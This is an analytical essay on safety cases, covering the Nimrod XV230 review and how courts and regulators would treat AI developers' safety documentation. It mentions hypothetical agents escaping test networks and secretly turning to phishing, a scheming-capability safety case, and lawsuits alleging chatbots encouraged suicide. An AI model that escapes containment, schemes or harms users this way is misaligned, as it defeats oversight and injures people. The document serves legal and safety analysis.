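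### What each party heard, and what it could have checked

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified, and he criticised three of its managers by name. According to the Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, he held the chief airworthiness engineer most responsible for poor planning and execution, and said the engineer wanted above all to produce an impressive set of reports on time. He also said that the task leader was not open about the gaps, and that the flight systems and avionics manager was willing to let the customer be misled.

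BAE Systems cannot claim to have relied in good faith on its own conclusion, at least about whether the work was complete. The MOD team's case is harder to judge. It had hired the company that knew the aircraft best, the company had told it the work was done, and an independent adviser was present. Careful customers often accept a specialist's word with less assurance than this. Haddon-Cave nevertheless held that the team bore substantial responsibility, because it failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully or check the work in any other way. The team also ignored its own safety management plan. Being misled is a weaker excuse when the customer already has the document that would correct the impression.

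Senior members of the team also relied on their juniors. The head of air vehicle, who was supposed to manage the project, delegated it "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience to run it. The safety manager assessed hazards himself in what Haddon-Cave called a "slapdash" manner, and did not tell his superiors when he realised that he had overlooked important matters. Haddon-Cave considered this concealment the safety manager's most serious failing, but also said that he should not have been put in that position with so little supervision. The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, therefore did not get a full account from his staff. Haddon-Cave still found that Baber had not taken reasonable care in signing off the project and had failed to follow processes he had introduced.

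QinetiQ had been brought in to provide the outside check. Its representative arrived at the critical handover meeting inadequately briefed, and the firm later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports, which breached the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave gave QinetiQ "a share" of responsibility, and BAE Systems and the MOD team "substantial" responsibility each. Part of the trouble was that QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the MOD team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

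Anyone who saw the approvals would have had good reason to think that several groups of experts had examined the work. Suppose a careful reader has a 90% chance of noticing that 40% of the hazards are open. Two careful readers working independently would both miss it 1% of the time. Two people who sign without reading properly provide almost none of that protection, but their signatures look the same. To judge whether later reliance was reasonable, an investigator therefore has to find out what each reviewer read as well as what they signed.

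The 14 people on board had the most at stake, but they had less opportunity than anyone to check the safety case. If few people at Kinloss knew of it, the crew can hardly have relied on it directly. They relied on the MOD's decision to keep the aircraft flying, and nothing in Haddon-Cave's account suggests that they could have questioned the rating of H73.

### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

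Haddon-Cave attributes the failure of so many people to do more to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a matter of paperwork, and people who are already sure of the conclusion can mistake an open hazard for an unfinished form.

A long service record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a fleet has had no fire of a certain type in 30 years, and that such fires would occur at random at a steady rate of *r* per year. The probability of a clean record is then

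P(no fire in 30 years) = e^(−30r).

This probability drops below 5% only when *r* exceeds about 0.1. Thirty years without a fire are therefore strong evidence against a rate of more than one fire a decade, but weak evidence against one fire every 20 years, which would produce the same record about 22% of the time.

The rate also probably was not steady. By Haddon-Cave's account, fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had used them more heavily since the late 1990s in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about half of the period. Much of the reassuring record therefore came from years when the aircraft were newer and their use was less demanding. The same two objections apply to an AI developer who cites a year of uneventful deployment, especially if the developer has since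 given the model new tools.

A safety case should expose an assumption of this kind by requiring someone to defend it, but the form of the document can let it go unquestioned. Haddon-Cave lists the self-fulfilling prophecy among a dozen weaknesses of military safety cases, meaning that authors set out to argue that a platform is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He adopted a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where further action is needed. With H73 open, an author would have struggled to argue that the risks from the duct were controlled.

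### What the documents could show and what needed witnesses

The main findings differ in how far a reader could have reached them from the safety case alone.

| Finding | What the documents could show | What else an investigator needed |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems had not finished assessing H73 | Its status, "Open" and "Unclassified" | Very little |
| The MOD team was wrong to rate H73 "Tolerable" | The rating | Knowledge of the aircraft and earlier incidents |
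| BAE Systems misled its customer | The number of unresolved hazards | Accounts of the 2004 meetings |
| QinetiQ approved reports it had not read | The approval | Evidence of what its staff did before signing |
| Budget cuts distracted the MOD team | Nothing | Interviews, savings targets and minutes |

Even the technical findings needed some knowledge from outside the documents. Haddon-Cave notes that the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel and hot pipes sat close together, an omission that readers can't see unless they know how the aircraft is built.

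The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* gives the evidence on budget cuts. In July 1998 an airworthiness team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September show officials dismissing the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The MOD's logistics organisation then set out to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demand for the aircraft. Baber told Haddon-Cave in interview that he had felt "abandoned" when a tier of senior officers above him disappeared from the chain of airworthiness responsibility. A former senior RAF officer said that by 2004 anyone who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness.

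Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and the head of air vehicle but did not excuse them. He also criticised two successive heads of the logistics organisation, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Nothing in his published criticisms indicates that either man wrote or approved any part of the safety case. A review of only the safety case's claims would probably have missed both men. Leveson's approach, which starts from the people who controlled the process, would have led to them sooner.

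This very poor safety case was still useful as a record. It showed that someone had thought of the fire, that the assessment had not been finished, and who had later accepted the risk. Without it, investigators would have had to rely on memories and design drawings to decide whether anybody knew of the danger. But the same gaps could have been found in 2004. Nobody tested the document in the two years before the crash, and during that time it appeared to the MOD to settle a fire risk that it had left open.

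Haddon-Cave goes further and says that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the loss. Careful work would very likely have identified the risk, given that H73 was already on the list, but preventing the accident would also have required someone to act on it. The MOD could have stopped refuelling these aircraft in the air, as a ministerial statement carried by WiredGov confirms it did after the accident. It is less certain that commanders would have given up that capability in the middle of two wars because of a hazard assessment.

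### Replies and consequences

According to Army Technology, before the review appeared Baber conceded at the inquest in Oxford that mistakes in the hazard assessment had let the fault go unnoticed, and that placing fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave, who like the coroner was legally trained, thought this recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. He also rejected the coroner's remark that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

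On the day of publication the Defence Secretary apologised again on behalf of the MOD and the RAF, and accepted that Haddon-Cave had identified areas where "we have failed in our duty". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* contains a company statement that, judging by the work it describes, almost certainly came from BAE Systems. The company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologised unreservedly. That admission is narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company had deliberately withheld the scale of the gaps.

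*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, defends Baber. It argues that, under the regulations, he should have inherited a safety case that was already being maintained, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one at all. Haddon-Cave dates the requirement to September 2002, so the argument depends on whether earlier rules already imposed it. If they did, his predecessors share some of the blame, but that would not show that he took proper care over the work he signed.

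The consequences for the ten people named in the review varied. When it came out, The Independent reported that Baber had been promoted to air commodore and was still serving. The head of air vehicle was also still serving, the safety manager had left the MOD, and both former logistics chiefs had retired. Some of the bereaved families considered seeking a prosecution, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nimrod families may pursue corporate manslaughter charges*. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 came into force only in April 2008 and does not apply to earlier conduct, so prosecutors would have had to use the older common-law offence and prove that a senior individual was personally guilty of it. Haddon-Cave's findings could inform such a case or a claim for compensation, but would not bind the court in either.

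The effect on regulation is much clearer. Haddon-Cave counted 84 recommendations in his review, and the government accepted almost all of them. The MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority as a dedicated regulator in April 2010, and the authority issued a new set of regulations in August 2011. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case, but in a different form. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise "Risk Case", backed by one risk register and owned by the regulator. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role.

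The new name does not seem to have lasted. *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual, still uses the term Air System Safety Case, though its chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as its example. There is also some reason to doubt how far practice changed. The RAF grounded its Sentry early-warning aircraft in November 2016 after an inspection found electrical faults. Aerossurance reports that a seminar at the MOD's procurement headquarters in 2017 discussed poor wiring maintenance and the Sentry's continued use of an insulation material implicated in a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance thought this cast doubt on progress since 2006, but credited the official newly responsible for the fleet's airworthiness with taking clear action.

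## How a court would use a safety case to judge negligence

A court hearing a negligence claim has a narrower task than Haddon-Cave, who could criticise anyone whose conduct had contributed to the loss of XV230. The claimant must prove that four things are each more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates for that kind of harm. A safety case can be relevant to all four, but mostly to breach. This section starts with American law because the main suits against AI developers are in the United States, and it assumes that the claimant has obtained the safety case.

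### Duty

A duty of care is rarely in doubt when someone is physically injured. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products.

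A hazard log can help show who was foreseeably at risk. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. If a developer's hazard log listed theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training), a claimant could argue that the developer had the same duty.

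Foreseeing a type of crime is different from foreseeing a particular one. In a federal suit in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A developer whose hazard log listed users planning violence could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger. But it could still claim that nothing had alerted it to the particular user, and the claimant would need monitoring records to rebut that.

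The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm, so a claim may fail even with clear proof that the developer foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence law, the customer probably cannot recover from the developer. He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) as partial authority. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against a bank over an employee's fraud because the bank knew or should have known that the employee posed a special risk. If courts accept the analogy, a developer's own test results showing that a model deceives people could help establish the duty.

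### Breach

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care. An entry in the hazard log is evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. A record that managers rejected a safeguard proposed by engineers is evidence that a precaution was available, and perhaps of what it would have cost. Under section 12 of the Restatement, courts also consider any knowledge a defendant has that most people lack. A developer that has studied a danger closely therefore can't excuse itself by saying that others were unaware of it.

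The same documents can protect the developer. They may show that it searched for the danger with good methods, responded to outside criticism and had sound reasons for preferring one safeguard to another. Rejecting a safeguard is not necessarily careless, because the safeguard may have duplicated an existing one or created a new danger. If nobody wrote the reasons down, witnesses have to reconstruct them years later, when a jury has good reason to be sceptical. Ramakrishnan recognises that a company can offer its record of diligence as proof of care, but that the record also gives claimants' lawyers evidence of what the company knew.

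A claimant does not always need the safety case. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from a type of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a version for AI models that clearly malfunction, for example by urging a user to commit suicide. The claimant could then reach the jury without any other evidence of breach, and the developer would mainly use the safety case to rebut the inference.

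Reasonable care can also require not releasing a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A safety case could likewise show that the remaining risk was unreasonable even though the developer had installed every available safeguard.

### Causation

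The claimant must prove that the developer's breach caused the harm, not only that the model did. Suppose a developer skips a test and its model later gives someone dangerous medical advice. The claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have acted on it.

A safety case can supply the second part of that proof. Suppose the developer wrote in it that it would postpone release if a model gave dangerous advice in more than 1% of test conversations, and an expert who runs the missing test for the claimant finds a rate of 4%. The developer would struggle to argue that it would have released the model anyway. The safety case can also help the defence. If the missing test concerned cyberattacks, skipping it had nothing to do with the medical advice. Section 29 of the Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made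 the conduct negligent, and a safety case usually states which risk each test or safeguard addresses.

Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman who developed a fatal lung disease after a doctor prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that when an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a court has enough to support a finding of causation. Ramakrishnan observes that claimants with strong evidence of breach generally get some leeway on causation. A safety case that gives strong evidence of breach could therefore help a claimant on causation, even if it doesn't cover the causal question.

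### Damage

Medical records and repair bills are more useful than a safety case for proving a claimant's loss. A developer's estimate that an accident could cost $1 billion doesn't determine how much any victim receives.

The safety case matters more for punitive damages. Under section 908 of the Restatement (Second), a court can award these for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to the rights of others. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that managers had known of the danger and of inexpensive ways to reduce it. A developer would be in a similar position if it recorded a serious danger, calculated the cost of fixing it, and then decided against the fix for no good reason.

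### How courts set the standard of care

Section 3 of the Restatement gives three main factors for deciding whether care was reasonable: how likely the harm was, how severe it could be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

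B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction.

Suppose an independent monitor for a programme of hacking tests would cost $2 million, and an escaped agent could cause $1 billion in damage. If the safety case put the avoidable risk at 0.1%, the monitor would have prevented an expected loss of $1 million, and leaving it out looks reasonable. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 million and the omission looks negligent. The expected loss equals the cost of the monitor at 0.2%.

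Anyone can do this arithmetic, so the parties would instead dispute whether the recorded estimate was reasonable when the developer made it. The engineers might have based the 0.1% on 200 simulated programmes in which no agent escaped. If the true risk had been 0.5%, they would still have had about a 37% chance of seeing no escapes. To rule out a risk above 0.2% with 95% confidence, they would have needed about 1,500 simulations without an escape. The claimant's expert could therefore accept every test result and still argue that the estimate had little support. The developer might reply that it also relied on its experience with earlier models, but this would be more convincing if the safety case mentioned that experience.

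A single figure can also hide doubts that would have changed the decision. If the engineers were 75% confident that the risk was 0.1% but thought there was a 25% chance that it was 0.5%, their average estimate was 0.2%, the level at which the monitor becomes worth buying. The escape is weaker evidence that the risk was 0.5% than a jury may suppose, because it is only five times as likely at 0.5% as at 0.1%. In any case, the developer did not know about the escape when it made the decision.

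Juries seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lives and lost privacy also have no agreed price. Lawyers on both sides can still use the formula to organise their evidence about a precaution.

Courts also look at what other companies do. Under section 13 of the Restatement, following industry custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither decides the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies and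 their practices change quickly, so its customs are weak evidence of what is reasonable. A court could find a developer negligent even if its safety case was as good as its competitors'.

A company's own rules are usually admissible but not conclusive. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider the police department's safety rules for drivers. New York's courts are more cautious. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the state's highest court refused to base liability on internal rules that demanded more than ordinary care. If a developer promises in its safety case to repeat a network scan before every test but doesn't, a New York court would first ask whether reasonable care required the extra scans.

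Claimants are already using developers' published rules in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, who allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medicine. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour, which bars users from overriding the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firmer safeguard. The Model Spec may help the family show that such a safeguard was possible, but they still have to prove that reasonable care required one for prescription advice. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court and had said only that the case was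 heartbreaking and that it had since discontinued the model.

Under section 14 of the Restatement, a defendant that breaks a safety law without excuse is negligent if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under section 16, complying with the law is evidence of care but not proof of it, because a careful company might do more than the law requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as typically necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. A regulator's acceptance of a safety case would therefore help a developer in court, but it would not prove that the developer took enough care.

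### The position in England

English courts also ask what a reasonable person would have done, but a judge normally decides the case and gives written reasons. The judge can therefore identify which claim in the safety case failed, whereas an American jury may return only a verdict.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside a ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in some 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent because the risk was so small. Lord Reid added that if a club could not play at a ground without creating a substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan uses this remark to argue that releasing a dangerous model can be negligent even when nobody knows how to make it safer.

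A company's knowledge can raise the standard of care in England too. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge said that an employer who knows more than most about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar point in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about hearing loss in knitting factories. Employers with ordinary knowledge could rely on official noise guidance until the late 1980s, but two larger companies that understood the danger better should have acted earlier. A company that writes a thorough safety case could likewise be held to a higher standard because it understands the risks better than most.

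English safety statutes often require a company to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when an unsupported tunnel wall collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a company may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the company must prove this. In the example above, the monitor costs $2 million and prevents an expected loss of $1 million. A cost of twice the expected loss may well not be grossly disproportionate, so leaving out the monitor could breach this duty even though it would not be negligent under the Hand formula.

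The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes such duties on employers, including towards people who don't work for them, and section 40 puts the burden of proof on the accused. It is less clear how far these duties cover harm from software that a developer supplies to others. Section 47 prevents injured people from suing simply because an employer broke one of the Act's general duties, so they still have to prove negligence. But a developer that wrote its safety case to meet the stricter test will have listed the precautions it considered and its reasons for rejecting any it didn't take, which is much of what a claimant would want to know.

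### Whether the claim was true and whether relying on it was reasonable

The truth of a claim and the reasonableness of relying on it are separate questions. The table gives the likely result of each combination.

| Claim | Reliance | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| True | Reasonable | No breach on this point; the cause lies elsewhere |
| True | Unreasonable | Careless, but usually no liability, because a proper check would have confirmed the claim |
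| False | Reasonable | No breach by the person who relied on it; whoever made the claim may be liable |
| False | Unreasonable | Breach, and liability if a proper check would have prevented the harm |

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a test network has no route to the internet, and a board approves the tests without reading the safety case. If the network is closed and an agent causes harm in some other way, the board was careless about the network, but that carelessness did not cause the harm. If the network is open because a competent outside firm missed a well-hidden route, the board may have been entitled to trust the firm's report, but not if an engineer had told the board about the route.

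A company cannot usually defend itself by showing that its board reasonably trusted its engineers. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence in the course of their work, so if an engineer carelessly wrote a false claim in the safety case, the company is responsible even if the directors acted sensibly. Whether the board's trust was reasonable matters more if the mistake came from outside the company, or if the claimant is suing a director personally or seeking punitive damages.

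A claim can also be true within its stated scope but false outside it, which is a particular danger for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

### A business customer's reliance

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a 2026 trial that examined this problem. For 12 weeks, a team of four played roles at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team tried to base RobotCorp's safety case partly on the one discussed earlier, in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims that the people in charge don't share).

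The main obstacle was that Google DeepMind's claim covered only use inside Google. An earlier review had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. On two of five stealth tests, human results varied so much that the comparison with the model could be reversed. The tests also did not show whether extra tools and memory would make the model stealthier. In response, the team limited the agent to product development and designed new controls. It also narrowed RobotCorp's decision to whether to invest in further controls and evidence, leaving deployment for later.

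Suppose RobotCorp had deployed the agent anyway, and harmful code made a robot injure a factory worker. Google DeepMind's claim might have been true of Google, but RobotCorp could hardly argue that it was reasonable to rely on that claim when the limits were in the document. The worker could show causation if a careful reader would have added controls or refused to deploy the agent. The worker could also sue Google as the model's developer, and Google could cite the same limits in its defence. A contract between the two companies might determine which of them ultimately paid, but it would not bind the worker.

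Few chief executives can check every part of a safety case, and the researchers don't expect them to. In their method, a decision-maker may defer to experts on part of the argument if they understand its role and record why trusting the experts is justified. The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they don't understand, noting whether the decision depends on each item. A chief executive who doesn't know how an evaluation works may need only its result. But if the decision depends on an assumption they don't understand, they must resolve the gap, justify deferring to someone else or decline to decide. The researchers say the register separates harmless ignorance from negligence.

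A court need not use the word in the same way, but the register would be useful evidence of what a customer took on trust and why. It would be very damaging if the chief executive had marked a gap as critical and gone ahead. The trial provides only limited support for the method, because the team gathered no evidence that the new controls would work and did not try out the tests it had devised for decision-makers. The researchers also do not settle how to justify a long chain of trust, similar to the one in which the Nimrod's approval failed. In their example, a chief executive defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers.

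### Whether negligence suits frontier AI

Many legal scholars doubt that negligence is the right basis for AI liability. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether the developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

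Weil therefore favours strict liability, which would give a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that no court would have thought to require. This matters most for harm to outsiders, who can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor. He also helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, for cases in which an AI agent does something that would be a wrong if a person did it. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly turns to phishing and identity theft. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen this.

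Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications. He thinks Weil is mistaken about the limits of the negligence inquiry, because courts can treat the release of a dangerous product as careless in itself, as *Lance v. Wyeth* shows. Society tolerates ordinary driving more readily than the release of a model that may behave dangerously for reasons nobody understands. He also found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers had instead said they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI's argument in the Florida State case does not clearly contradict him, because it concerns what a user planned.

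He also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to people who don't pay the developer. A freely available model that finds software flaws may help some attackers but help many more defenders, and a developer that had to pay for every attack might not release it. His other objection is that strict liability may provide weaker incentives when the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. The table adds the arithmetic, assuming the developer can lose no more than its assets.

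| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme under strict liability. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing after an accident. Under the Hand formula, though, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, because spending another $150 million would prevent a further $800 million in expected harm. If the court insisted on that standard, the developer would compare $200 million for the comprehensive programme with $60 million for the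 basic one, and choose the basic one. On these figures, negligence does better than strict liability only if the court accepts less care than the formula requires. Reputation and the chance of a lenient verdict could change the result, and Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is no substitute for regulation in advance.

Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer on the hardest cases than their labels suggest. Under both Weil's bill and Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the victim of the phishing agent would not have to identify a specific precaution that the developer missed. Only Ramakrishnan's doctrine, however, would let the developer escape liability by persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care, so a good safety case would help a developer far more under his rule.

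### What the record is worth under strict liability

Even under strict liability, the developer's conduct could affect how much it pays. Evidence that it knew of a danger and ignored it could lead to punitive damages and, as Ramakrishnan notes, to larger awards for pain and suffering. He also suspects that judges unsure about causation would still be influenced by how badly the developer had behaved, though perhaps without saying so.

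Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Some American courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, and judge warnings similarly. Ramakrishnan considers both tests close to negligence. A safety case that described a safer design, or a danger missing from the instructions, would be relevant under these tests.

Courts have not yet resolved whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was one, but only at an early stage of the case, and the parties later agreed to settle. Product liability also applies only to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially. If an agent escapes from a developer's internal tests, anyone it harms would normally have to sue for negligence, and the safety case for those tests could be central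 to their claim.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In one claim, for strict product liability, they argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

The complaint also criticizes OpenAI's testing of the model, GPT-4o, before release. According to Ramakrishnan, it alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google product by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that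 its public safety scorecard showed the model had passed. OpenAI also alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on causation.

Both accounts of the testing could be accurate, because a model can pass tests that are too short or too easy. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to explain why the results justified release, including whether the tests covered long conversations with a distressed teenager. If the family proves that Altman overruled his safety staff, it will have evidence that relying on the results was unreasonable. The family would still need to show that further testing would have led OpenAI to delay or change the model. The product-liability claim does not depend on that proof, though the same facts could support punitive damages.

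Florida also alleges negligence and cites the one-week evaluation in its June 2026 suit against OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Ramakrishnan reports that the plaintiffs in a suit over a killing and suicide go further, accusing Microsoft of approving the release through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". If that is true, Microsoft could hardly argue that it reasonably relied on OpenAI's results.

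The Raine case is now one of about a dozen coordinated cases against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate them on 30 January 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who would lead for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The cases are still at an early, organisational stage, well before any finding on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o with reasonable care.

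## How regulators enforce what a safety document says

A regulator can often act before anyone has been hurt, whereas a negligence claim needs an injured claimant and can take years to produce a finding. Depending on the law, the regulator can pursue a company for departing from its safety case, giving false information about safety, breaking its published policy or misleading the public.

| Law | Trigger | What the authorities must prove | Maximum sanction | Harm needed? |
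|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore regulations, regulation 28 | Not following the safety case | A departure from a procedure that may affect safety or the environment | Unlimited fine; two years in prison | No |
| Australian offshore regulations, section 2.45 | Work contrary to the safety case | The departure, but not fault | For a company, 500 penalty units (criminal) or 5,000 (civil) | No |
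| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 | False, misleading or withheld information | That the information was relevant to safety | Fine; five years in prison | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 25 | The same, followed by a serious accident | That accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of that kind of accident | Fine; 14 years in prison | Death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, misstating catastrophic risk, or failing to publish or report | The failure, or a materially false or misleading statement | $1 million per violation | No |
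| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to report, or making false statements | The failure or false statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models | The breach, and intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Deceptive statements | That they would probably mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | An order; penalties mainly for breaking one | No |
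| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Likely deception, or a breach of another law | $2,500 per violation | Not in a public prosecutor's case |

### The duty to conform

Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Regulation 28 of the current rules, *Duty to conform with safety case and notifications of operation*, then requires the operator or owner to ensure that people follow any procedure or arrangement in the current safety case that may affect safety or the environment.

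The duty covers the procedures and arrangements in a safety case, but not every claim. If similar rules applied to the developer in the earlier hacking example, the developer would breach them by switching off a monitor that the safety case said would run during every test. The false claim that the network had no route to the internet would not itself be a breach, because it is a factual claim and not a procedure. If the safety case had required a new scan after every change to the network, failing to run that scan would have been a breach.

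An operator that did not follow a procedure in its safety case has two defences, and must prove whichever it uses. One is that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's safety in the circumstances, and there was too little time to revise the safety case. The other is that someone else broke their legal duty to cooperate, even though the operator had taken all reasonable precautions to see that people followed the procedure. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets the penalties.

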